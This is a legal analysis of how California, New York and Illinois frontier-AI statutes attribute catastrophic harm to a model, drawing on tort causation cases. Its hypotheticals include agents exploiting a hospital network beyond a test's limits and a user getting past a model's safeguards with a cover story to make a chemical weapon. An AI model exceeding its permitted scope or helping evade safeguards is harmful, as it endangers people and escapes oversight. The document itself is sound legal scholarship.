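# Attributing catastrophic harm to a single frontier model in US state AI statutes

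## How law decides what caused a harm, and what frontier AI statutes use causation for

Frontier AI statutes are US state laws that place duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and legislators there have proposed others that never took effect. The laws concern disasters that kill or badly hurt dozens of people, or cause property losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The disasters must also happen in particular ways, such as through a biological weapon or a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without supervision. Each law counts a disaster only if a developer's model caused it, enabled it or contributed to it, and the laws differ in which of these verbs they use.

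The link is easy enough to apply when only one model is involved, but it is harder to say whose model caused a disaster when several systems contribute. Suppose a hospital group hires a contractor to test its network for weaknesses. The contractor sets up two agents, meaning AI models that act through software tools over many steps. The first runs on Company A's model and finds an unpatched flaw. The second runs on Company B's model and, after receiving the flaw from the first, writes a program to exploit it. While nobody is watching, a remote-administration tool from a third firm copies the program to every machine it can reach, far outside the limits of the test. Equipment on the wards stops working, and 60 patients die or suffer serious injury.

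### The tests that courts use

Courts have long answered questions like this, mostly in tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. They start with the but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. If a plumber leaves a joint loose and the ceiling below comes down overnight, his mistake is a but-for cause because the ceiling would have stayed up had he tightened the joint. In the hospital case, nearly everyone involved is a but-for cause. Without A's model, nobody would have found the flaw. Without B's, there would have been no program to run, and without the tool, the damage would have stopped at one machine. The contractor and whoever at the hospital failed to install the patch are but-for causes too, and the test offers no way to rank them all.

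The but-for test also fails when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm alone. Suppose two neighbors each light a careless bonfire, and the fires spread, meet at a third neighbor's shed and destroy it. If either fire alone would have destroyed the shed, each neighbor can truthfully say that it would have burned without him. To avoid letting both off, courts ask whether each person's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

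The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's model civil jury instruction on causation, treats a factor as substantial if a reasonable person would say that it contributed to the harm. The factor must be "more than a remote or trivial" one, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence restores the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges are to omit that sentence in cases like the bonfires, where independent forces operate at the same time and each would have been enough to cause the harm. The exception covers forces that were actually operating, so on its face it does not cover a spare model that could have done A's work but never ran.

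Even a small contribution to a harm can be a substantial factor in causing it. The notes to the instruction quote a California decision under which an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part in the harm is not enough, but "a very minor force that does cause harm" is. They also quote a warning against putting much weight on the word "substantial", because defendants whose conduct was plainly a but-for cause have used the word to argue that their part was too small to matter. A developer whose model performed one of forty steps might well try the same argument. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant also cannot avoid responsibility just because there was another substantial factor.

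In the notes to the first instruction, "conduct" means the culpable acts or omissions behind the lawsuit, such as negligence or a product defect. A California court hearing the hospital case would therefore ask what would have happened without Company A's wrongdoing, which is a narrower question than what would have happened without A's model. The AI statutes mostly apply their causal verbs to the model, or to the developer's building and releasing it, without mentioning fault. Under the same notes, the plaintiff must show that the conduct was more likely than not a cause, and if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant. That rule could settle the case if no one can tell from the logs which agent wrote the program.

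Even a proven cause may be too distant from the harm for a court to hold anyone responsible. Courts decide this by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, a question that Illinois law separates most cleanly from the rest of causation. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *First Springfield Bank & Trust v. Galman* (1999), a tanker driver had parked illegally in the middle of a block. An 18-year-old student walked past the marked crosswalk, stepped out in front of the truck and ran into the path of a car. Conduct is a cause in fact if it was "a material element and a substantial factor" in the injury, which in Illinois means that the injury would not have occurred without it. The illegal parking was a cause in fact, because with a clear view of the road the student would presumably have timed her crossing better. Conduct is a legal cause only if the injury is of a type that a reasonable person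 would see as its likely result. The parking was not a legal cause, because nothing about it made it likely that a pedestrian would ignore an open crosswalk and cross mid-block without a clear view of traffic.

The court accepted that an earlier case could come out differently because the bus driver there had stopped across the crosswalk, leaving pedestrians no choice but to walk around the bus, and a boy who did so walked into traffic. The distinction between the two cases is sensible but hardly sharp. A jury and an appellate court had both found against the tanker driver, and one dissenting justice thought the majority had substituted its own judgment for the jury's.

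Causation is often difficult to decide when another person acts between the defendant's conduct and the injury, which lawyers call an intervening act. The leading New York example is the Court of Appeals' decision in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp* (1980). A contractor had protected a street excavation with a single wooden barricade. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication lost consciousness, crashed through the barricade and struck a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel. The contractor argued that this was a freak accident and that the driver alone was to blame. The court held that an intervening act does not automatically break the causal link. It depends on whether the act was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the defendant created. A car entering the site was "the very same risk" that made the weak barricade negligent, and the contractor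 did not have to foresee the seizure to be liable. The court upheld the jury's verdict, which put 55% of the liability on the contractor, 35% on the driver and 10% on the utility that had commissioned the work.

A later act that breaks the link is a superseding cause. The New York judges gave the example of a rental company that supplies a car with a faulty trunk lid. The customer pulls over to fix the lid, and another motorist carelessly runs into him. He was standing there because of the faulty lid, but being hit by a car is not the risk that makes a faulty lid dangerous. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that the other person acted later, that the act was highly unusual or extraordinary, that the defendant had no reason to expect wrongdoing, and that the harm was of a different kind from what the defendant's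 own conduct could have been expected to produce.

In the hospital case, these rules would do little to protect Company B if its fault was releasing a model that writes working attack programs for anyone who asks, because misuse of such a program is exactly the risk in question. It is less clear whether an agent running on another company's model can be an intervening actor, since the cases mostly concern people. The general definition quoted in the California notes covers "an act of a third person or other force", which seems broad enough to include an agent.

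### "Material contribution" in British law

The newer AI statutes use a different verb from these tests and refer to risk to which a model will "materially contribute". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has a full list of definitions but doesn't define that phrase. The phrase has an established meaning in English tort law, which goes back to *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords.

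Wardlaw developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust during eight years of work in a foundry. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and his employer had no means of preventing it. The rest came from swing grinders whose extraction system the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of safety regulations. Nobody could show that the grinder dust alone would have made him ill, or that he would have stayed healthy without it. The Privy Council's *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016) recounts that Lord Reid attributed the disease to both sources and refused to ask which was the more probable cause. He held the employer liable because the grinders had added more than a negligible quantity of dust, and wrote that how much is enough "must be a question of degree". The Privy Council described the grinder dust as a partial cause of the whole disease, as distinct from a cause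 of part of it.

This principle is an imperfect fit for harm that several models produce together. Two machines that give off silica contribute different amounts of the same substance, whereas a discovered flaw, an attack program and a distribution tool are different things with no common scale on which to weigh them. The patient's lawyer in *Williams* also argued that the principle applies only where causes accumulate, and not where any one of several possible causes may have done all the damage.

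British decisions do not bind American courts. A judge in California or Illinois might read *Bonnington* for help but would more likely apply the state's own tests. If an Illinois judge took "materially contribute" to mean the same as "material element", the but-for test would also apply, and a developer could avoid responsibility by showing that the disaster would have happened anyway.

### Four uses of a causal definition

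In a tort case, causation helps decide who pays. AI statutes use it to set what a developer must assess, decide what the developer must report, trigger penalties after harm, and grant immunity. The same wording can have quite different effects depending on the use.

Causation first matters in risk assessment, before anyone has been hurt and without any need to settle who is to blame. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The definition of that term contains the causal phrase, so the phrase determines which scenarios developers must consider, and a broader phrase covers more of them.

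Under the same law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. One kind of incident is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. To identify this kind, the developer has to judge causation quickly, with whatever evidence it holds. In the hospital case, Company A would have its own model's records but might know very little about what B's model or the tool did next.

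Penalties are the use of causation closest to ordinary litigation. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, reserved its largest fines for violations that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. These fines were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For harm to count, the developer's violation had to have caused it, so proof that the model had contributed would not have been enough. SB 53 fines large developers up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement or departing from their own framework, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

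In the other three uses, a developer generally gains from a narrow reading of the causal words, but when a statute grants immunity, it would want a wide one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms "caused by the frontier model" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a court read "caused by" to mean the sole or main cause, a disaster that two models produced together could fall outside the immunity, even though each developer could still be sued under the substantial-factor test. OpenAI backs the bill, but experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass.

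### Risk before the event and harm after it

The uses also differ in when somebody has to answer the causal question. Assessing the "risk that" a model will contribute to a disaster means working out beforehand what could go wrong and how likely it is, as a bridge inspector does for every load and storm the bridge might meet. Whether a harm was "caused by" a model is a question about one event that has already happened, like an investigator's question about why a bridge collapsed.

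The probabilities also differ. A developer might estimate a 1-in-500 chance that its model will help bring about a mass-casualty cyberattack in the coming year. Though unlikely, that may still be a material risk that the developer has to assess and manage. After an attack, the estimate is of little use in deciding whether the model contributed to it, which in a civil case must be shown to be more likely than not. The developer may have been right that the risk was serious even if its model played no part in the attack.

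Legislators have combined the two questions in opposite orders. SB 1047 first defined a harm in backward-looking terms, then required developers to guard against an unreasonable risk of it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the state's RAISE Act, did the same. SB 53 defines the risk first, then uses it to identify the harm that must be reported. That order leaves a gap because a catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to be "foreseeable". A developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen was not the materialization of a catastrophic risk, and that this ground for reporting therefore does not apply, however large a part its model played.

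New York has since amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety and Transparency Law for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. BillTrack50's (2026) last entry for SB 3444, dated May 22, 2026, shows the bill still in committee.

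| Law or bill | Date | Status | Causal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Harm "caused or materially enabled by" a model |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Introduced March 2025 | Replaced by the amended version | Harm "caused or materially enabled by" a developer's use, storage or release of a model |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | In force | Risk that a developer's work with a model "will materially contribute" to harm |
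| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced February 2026 | In committee, May 2026 | Harm "caused by the frontier model" |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Virtually the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Virtually the same as SB 53 |

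## 2024: California's SB 1047 and harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model

SB 1047 is the oldest of the bills in the table above, and legislators rewrote its causal test several times before passing it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendments between March and late August. The final version applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models made by heavily retraining one of these.

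### From "hazardous capability" to "materially enabled"

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes the bill's test at the time, which concerned what a model could do rather than what it had done. A model had a "hazardous capability" if it could help people bring about a catastrophe that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. These catastrophes included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, developers had to decide whether they could reasonably rule out such a capability and, if they couldn't, put safeguards in place.

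Suppose a group would need two years and a trained chemist to make a nerve agent without AI, but only four months and no chemist with a model's help. Under SB 1047, that model would have a hazardous capability, though it probably wouldn't if it saved the group only a week. The bill compared this help with what the group could do without any covered model, so a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that a rival's model would have helped just as much. A capability also counted if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model.

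In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the bill's comparison of how hard a harm would be to cause with and without the model. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered the robot, even though the model itself carried out the stabbings, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere.

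The committee's version therefore covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model and excluded harms from publicly accessible information. The committee called this imperfect too, partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI. For example, one company's model could post on a forum instructions for making a pathogen, and other companies could then argue that their models had only repeated what was already public.

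"Enabled" was also a broad word. A model that translated the lease on a terrorist group's laboratory would, in a sense, have enabled whatever the group made there. The law firm Foley (2024) described the July 3 version as covering models that could "cause or enable" a critical harm, but by August 22 the phrase was "caused or materially enabled". The bill never defined "materially". The word presumably excludes translating the lease, but it is unclear how much more a model would have to do. Lawyers could have disputed its meaning much as they dispute "substantial" in tort cases.

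| Version (2024) | Causal test | Harms left out | When a fine-tuned copy became a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | No separate list | Never |
| June 5 | The same, with small changes | No separate list | Above 25% of the original model's computing power |
| June 18, committee text | Harm "caused or enabled" by a model | Harm from publicly accessible information | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
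| August 22 and final | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model | Three exclusions | At 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |

### The final definition and its exclusions

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
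- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

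The bill didn't say how many victims count as "mass casualties", so people could have disputed whether even the 60 patients in the hospital case were enough.

The items on cyberattacks and unsupervised conduct refer to "a model" and "an artificial intelligence model", without requiring that model to be a covered one. Suppose that in the hospital case, Company A's model found the flaw and Company B's model wrote the attack program, but only A's model is large enough to be covered. Company A could still fall within the definition, because its covered model materially enabled an attack that B's smaller model carried out.

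Three exclusions narrowed the definition. The one for public information now required that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model. This dealt with at least part of the committee's worry about AI-written information. It also kept developers from relying on sources that only specialists could use. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to help someone release a bioweapon would still count as a critical harm.

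The combination exclusion bears most directly on joint harm. It dealt with harm that a covered model caused together with other software, which expressly included other models. Such harm did not count unless the covered model had made a material contribution to "the other software's ability" to bring it about. If a chemical plant adds a chatbot to its control software to answer employees' questions, and the control software then vents a toxic gas because of an old bug, the exclusion seems meant to keep the chatbot's developer from being held responsible.

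The wording is odd, though, because the exclusion depends on what the model contributed to the other software's ability, not on what it contributed to the harm. In many cases this makes no difference. A's model told B's agent where the flaw was, which made B's agent more able to do damage, and B's model gave the remote-administration tool something destructive to spread. But if there had been no such tool and B's agent had attacked each machine itself, the only other software would have been A's agent. That agent had finished its work before B's began, so it is hard to see how B's model made it more capable of anything. Read literally, the exclusion could have let off the developer of the model that did the most damage.

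A court would probably have resisted that result. The bill instructed courts to read it liberally to carry out its purposes, and a judge could have said that A's discovery only became dangerous once B's model was there to exploit it. That reading is reasonable, but it isn't obvious from the text.

The last exclusion covered harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable through its "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. Storage matters because thieves might copy a model from a badly secured server. Calvin explained that the exclusion was meant to address people who modify a safe model and make it dangerous, which was the subject of most of the dispute between the bill's supporters and opponents. On its face, though, the exclusion does very little, because if a model materially enabled a harm, the developer's creation of it would seem to have done so too.

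### Modified copies and the fine-tuning threshold

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. It can make a model better at writing legal briefs, but it can also remove the model's refusals to help with weapons. SB 1047 therefore had to define when the original developer was still responsible for a modified model and when someone else became responsible. It used the term "covered model derivative", which included various copies of a covered model, and set a threshold for treating the fine-tuner as a developer too. A fine-tuner met that threshold by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million on them.

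Suppose cloud computing costs $1 for every 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations cost $100 million. A robotics company downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations, for $40 million. The result is a new covered model and the company is its developer, so its duties include safety testing, a written safety protocol, annual audits and incident reports. A medical software firm fine-tunes the same model with 2 × 10^24 operations, for $2 million. The firm is not a developer and has no duties under the bill, even if its fine-tuning makes the model much more dangerous.

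The original developer remains responsible for covered model derivatives. The official text lists four kinds: an unmodified copy, a copy with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", a copy combined with other software, and a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. The medical firm spent only $2 million, so, perhaps unexpectedly, its fine-tuned model on its own is none of these.

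This looks like a drafting mistake. In Foley's description of the July version, fine-tuned copies below the computing threshold were derivatives whatever they cost. The August amendments added the $10 million figure, which Calvin presented as a way to protect small fine-tuners from becoming developers. He does not suggest that the sponsors also wanted to stop treating cheaply modified copies as derivatives. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the amended bill in its supporters' terms, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Lawyers seem to have found the clause confusing too. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, when the bill set that number as the maximum.

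The mistake might not have mattered much in practice. Once the medical firm connects its model to other software, the result is arguably a derivative under that part of the list. Hardly anyone uses a model without such a connection, and an agent always has one. The firm's model might also qualify as a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning if the firm gave it new tools or data. And the definition of critical harm included harm that the original covered model had materially enabled, which could cover harm done by a modified copy.

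Falling prices would have opened another gap. At 20 cents for every 10^18 operations, the robotics company's fine-tuning would have cost only $8 million. That is too little for its model to count as a new covered model, but the fine-tuning would have used too much computing power for the model to count as a fine-tuned derivative.

According to the June committee analysis, responsibility for a model "switches over" to the fine-tuner at the threshold. The final text made the fine-tuner a developer but did not expressly release the original developer. Before training a model, a developer had to write a testing procedure that addressed the possibility that people would use the model to "create another covered model" capable of critical harm. If the robotics company's version caused a disaster, that company and the original developer might both have been held responsible for their part in it.

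The committee doubted that original developers could guard, as the bill expected, against retraining that fell below the threshold of nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training run. Far less retraining than that can change a model. Leaked figures, which the committee warned might not be fully reliable, indicated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure.

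The California Legislature's June 5 draft had set the threshold for treating a fine-tuner as a developer at 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a fine-tuner would have had to use more than 2.5 × 10^26. The fixed threshold that replaced it would have made that fine-tuner a developer with much less computing power. The committee also wanted to let a state body adjust the threshold from 2027, once there was better evidence about how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

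### Tracing harm, reporting incidents and paying for them

Before using or releasing a covered model, SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care to ensure that the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any critical harms that resulted, could be accurately and reliably attributed to them. The bill's other provisions would have been of little use if investigators could not tell which model had done what. The spring version also required the developer to make harm traceable to "any user responsible", but the final text didn't mention users.

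The bill left developers to work out how to make harm attributable to their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs and link them to customer accounts. With an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, the developer cannot see how downloaded copies are used, and whoever modifies the model may be able to remove any identifying marks. The duties to maintain a shutdown capability and to report incidents extended only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The attribution duty had no such limit, but it applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", which presumably excused developers where attribution was impossible.

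In the hospital case, good records from both companies would show that A's model found the flaw and B's model wrote the program, which is much of what an investigator would want to know. The records would not establish whether each contribution was material. The bill required each developer to make its own model's actions traceable, but it did not require anyone to record how the agents passed information between them.

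The bill also required developers to report "artificial intelligence safety incidents" to the state attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. An event could count before anyone was hurt if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. The model could act on its own, other than at a user's request. Someone could steal, leak or misuse its weights, or the weights could escape. The controls on the model could critically fail. Or someone could use the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

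A developer therefore had to link the incident to a greater risk of disaster, which is easier to do in three days than linking a model to a disaster that has already happened. If the bill had become law, this definition would have been the natural starting point for assessing the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The caps on the largest fines rose with the cost of training, regardless of how much the model had contributed to the harm. Suppose Company A spent $1 billion on training and Company B spent $100 million, and both broke the law in ways that caused the hospital deaths. For a first violation, A's maximum fine would be $100 million and B's would be $10 million, even if B's model caused most of the harm.

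The caps were also unclear for fine-tuners. For a first violation, the robotics company might face a maximum of $4 million, based on its own $40 million in fine-tuning costs, or $14 million if the original training run counted too. Besides fines, the attorney general could ask for court orders and for monetary and punitive damages.

The bill's only rule on joint liability covered affiliated companies. A court could hold them jointly and severally liable, meaning that it could make any of them pay the whole amount, if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit or avoid liability and that structure hindered recovery of the money. A developer could not, for instance, put a risky model into a subsidiary with no assets to escape the fines. The rule did not divide responsibility between unrelated companies such as A and B.

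The bill also barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability under it to customers. If Company A required the hospital's contractor to cover Company A's liability in exchange for access to the model, that clause would be void. The contractor might still be liable for its own negligence, because the bill left other laws in place.

### Who answers for changes made downstream

Opponents argued that it was unreasonable to hold developers responsible for what other people did to their models. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a statement that developers of an open model "no longer have control" over it once a third party has downloaded it. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that the bill required developers to prevent downstream modifications, which would make large open models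 hard to develop or use in California. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because developers could not foresee or block every harmful use.

Some of these complaints were about provisions that the legislature had already changed. The statement in THE Journal was mainly about the duty to be able to shut a model down, which it described as extending to all derivative models. The June amendments had limited that duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, so nobody had to switch off copies on other people's computers. The more general objection still stood, because a company could release a model that behaved well in every test and a stranger could soon turn it into something dangerous.

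The sponsors answered that ordinary tort law already dealt with this. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe covered model to make it highly dangerous. He said the developer has not caused or materially enabled the harm if the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, but could be liable if its model really did help. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a but-for cause of the harm, or whether the malicious actor could have caused it anyway.

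This reading protects developers, but it also brings back part of the comparison that the committee removed in June, with a different baseline. The spring test compared the attack with one in which nobody had any covered model, while the but-for test removes only one developer's contribution. Suppose two companies have released open models that are equally good at designing toxins, and a terrorist group uses the first company's model. The first company can argue that the group would otherwise have used the second's, and the second can say that its model had nothing to do with the attack.

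In the spring version, both models would have had a hazardous capability. Under a strict but-for test, neither company may have materially enabled the harm, and this defense gets stronger as more dangerous models become available. California's exception for independent causes might not apply, since the second model never ran. The text did not rule out this argument, though a court might well have rejected it. Calvin's example is about someone who could have built a model himself, not someone who could have downloaded a different one, and the summary says only that judges would "often" look at but-for causation.

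The sponsors also answered by pointing to the standard of care, which the August amendments had changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care". Calvin described reasonable care as what a reasonable person would have done in the developer's situation. Courts would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that had tested its model against realistic attempts to modify it and had taken sensible precautions could therefore have a good defense even if someone later found a way around those precautions.

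This is a fairly strong reply to the claim that developers would automatically be liable for whatever other people did, but a weaker one to open-model developers, who have to take nearly all of their precautions before release. Once they have published a model's weights, they can't cut off a dangerous user or fix a faulty safeguard in the copies already in circulation, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If a few hundred examples were enough to turn a model into a capable assistant for making bioweapons, reasonable care might have meant not publishing its weights at all.

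Whether that counts against the bill depends on how dangerous such a model would be and how much good it would do if people could download it freely. The bill's supporters could reply that a developer shouldn't release a model that is so easy to turn into a weapon. Opponents could answer that a careful developer often can't identify such models in advance, and the committee's figures on fine-tuning give that argument some support.

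### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous.

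Newsom's argument about which models were covered also reveals a limit of the bill's causal definition, under which every critical harm had to involve a covered model or a derivative of one. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum to bring in cheaper models trained from scratch.

Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million training a model that only designs viruses, and a terrorist uses one of its designs to start an epidemic. The model would clearly have enabled the disaster, but the epidemic would not have been a critical harm under SB 1047 because the model was not a covered model. If the terrorist had also used a covered model to get the virus-design software running, the definition might have applied. Only the covered model's developer would then have had duties under the bill, even though the specialized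 model had designed the virus.

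## 2025: New York's first RAISE Act and harm done through another person

New York's first RAISE Act kept SB 1047's causal phrase. Both houses passed it on June 12, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as essentially a rewrite based on California's law. The new text replaced the original before the original took effect. The original is still of interest because, unlike SB 1047 and SB 53, it has a detailed test for when a developer is responsible for what another person does.

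### What counted as a critical harm

Under the text that the New York State Senate published, a critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model had to have caused or materially enabled it. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the conduct of an AI model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". In the second case, the conduct had to be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

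| Point | SB 1047, final version | First RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | "Mass casualties" or, for some kinds of harm, $500 million of damage | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage |
| What must cause or enable it | A covered model or a derivative | A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model |
| Cyberattacks | A separate item for critical infrastructure | Only if a model commits a crime without meaningful human intervention |
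| Other grave harms | Included | Not included |
| Public information and combined software | Exclusions for both | No exclusions |
| Harm that another person inflicts | No separate rule | Intervening-actor clause |

The act's causal phrase applies to what the developer did, whereas SB 1047's applied to the model. The difference rarely matters, since a model can hardly help anyone until its developer uses it, releases it or lets someone steal it. The act doesn't define "release". A company that offers a model over the internet without handing over its weights has presumably released it, because otherwise the definition would not cover most commercial use.

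As in SB 1047, the item on autonomous conduct refers to "an artificial intelligence model", so the model that commits the crime need not be the developer's. Company A could again fall within the definition because of an attack that Company B's smaller model carried out. However, the 60 victims in the hospital case would be too few to meet New York's threshold.

The requirement that no human meaningfully intervene leaves out many cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a frontier model to write an attack program, then picks each target and launches each attack himself, he could do $3 billion of damage without causing a critical harm. Under SB 1047, the same attacks might have counted if he had aimed them at critical infrastructure and the model had given him precise instructions.

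During debate, a member asked Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, why a plane crash that killed 87 passengers would not count when one that killed 110 might. Bores answered that existing law already dealt with liability after the event, and that the bill's definition of critical harm identified the extreme cases developers had to plan for. The act required large developers to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and barred them from deploying a model that created such a risk. Both duties depended on the definition, so anything that narrowed it also narrowed them.

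### The three conditions in the intervening-actor clause

If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it would not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of these conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a "substantial factor in bringing about the harm"
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities
- better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it

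The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the clause as describing when developers could be held responsible for harm done by another person. Strictly, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the developer must also have caused or materially enabled the harm. The difference is small in practice, since a substantial factor in a harm will nearly always have materially enabled it.

It is less clear who would have had to prove that the conditions held. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* discusses the clause under the heading "Legal defense", which suggests that the developer would have had the burden of proof, as with superseding cause in California. But the clause is part of the definition of critical harm, so a court could equally have required the state attorney general to prove each condition. The burden of proof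 could decide the case if the attacker was dead and had deleted his chat logs.

### A customer who builds a weapon

Suppose a man tells Company A's model that he is a student and spends six weeks asking it how to make and spread a toxic chemical. The model solves a production problem that he had been unable to solve for a year. He releases the chemical in a railway station, killing or seriously injuring 150 people. The company's own tests had shown that simple cover stories got past the model's safeguards, and its staff had already caught several customers trying to make similar weapons. The company had also built a filter that would have blocked his questions but had never switched it on. All three conditions probably hold, so the attack would count as a critical harm.

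Suppose he had already made the chemical by himself and used the model only to translate a pump manual. Company A's release of the model would hardly be a substantial factor in the deaths. It probably wouldn't have materially enabled them either, so the clause adds little to the basic definition in this case. A model that shortened his work from 13 months to 12 would be a harder case. Company A could argue that he would have attacked anyway, and the attorney general could reply that different people would have been in the station a month later.

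The "probable consequence" condition could fail even if the model's help were as decisive as before, but only if Company A had little reason to expect the attack. For example, the company might offer the model only to 40 research institutes and check every user, and the attacker might be a chemist with a spotless 20-year record. Any sensible list of risks would include a rogue insider, so his conduct is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, but few people would call it a probable consequence of giving the institutes access. The attack would then not be a critical harm, even if a cheap safeguard could have stopped it.

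With a model that anyone can use, the answer depends on whether a court considers the particular customer or customers in general. Suppose 10 million people use the model, and each has a 1-in-100-million chance per year of trying to build such a weapon with it. The chance that at least one will try is about 10% in a year and 63% over ten years. The clause refers to the conduct of "the intervening human actor", which suggests the court should consider the individual. But on that reading, hardly any crime would be a probable consequence of releasing a product to the public. Considering customers in general makes more sense, though even a 10% annual chance isn't "probable" in the ordinary sense.

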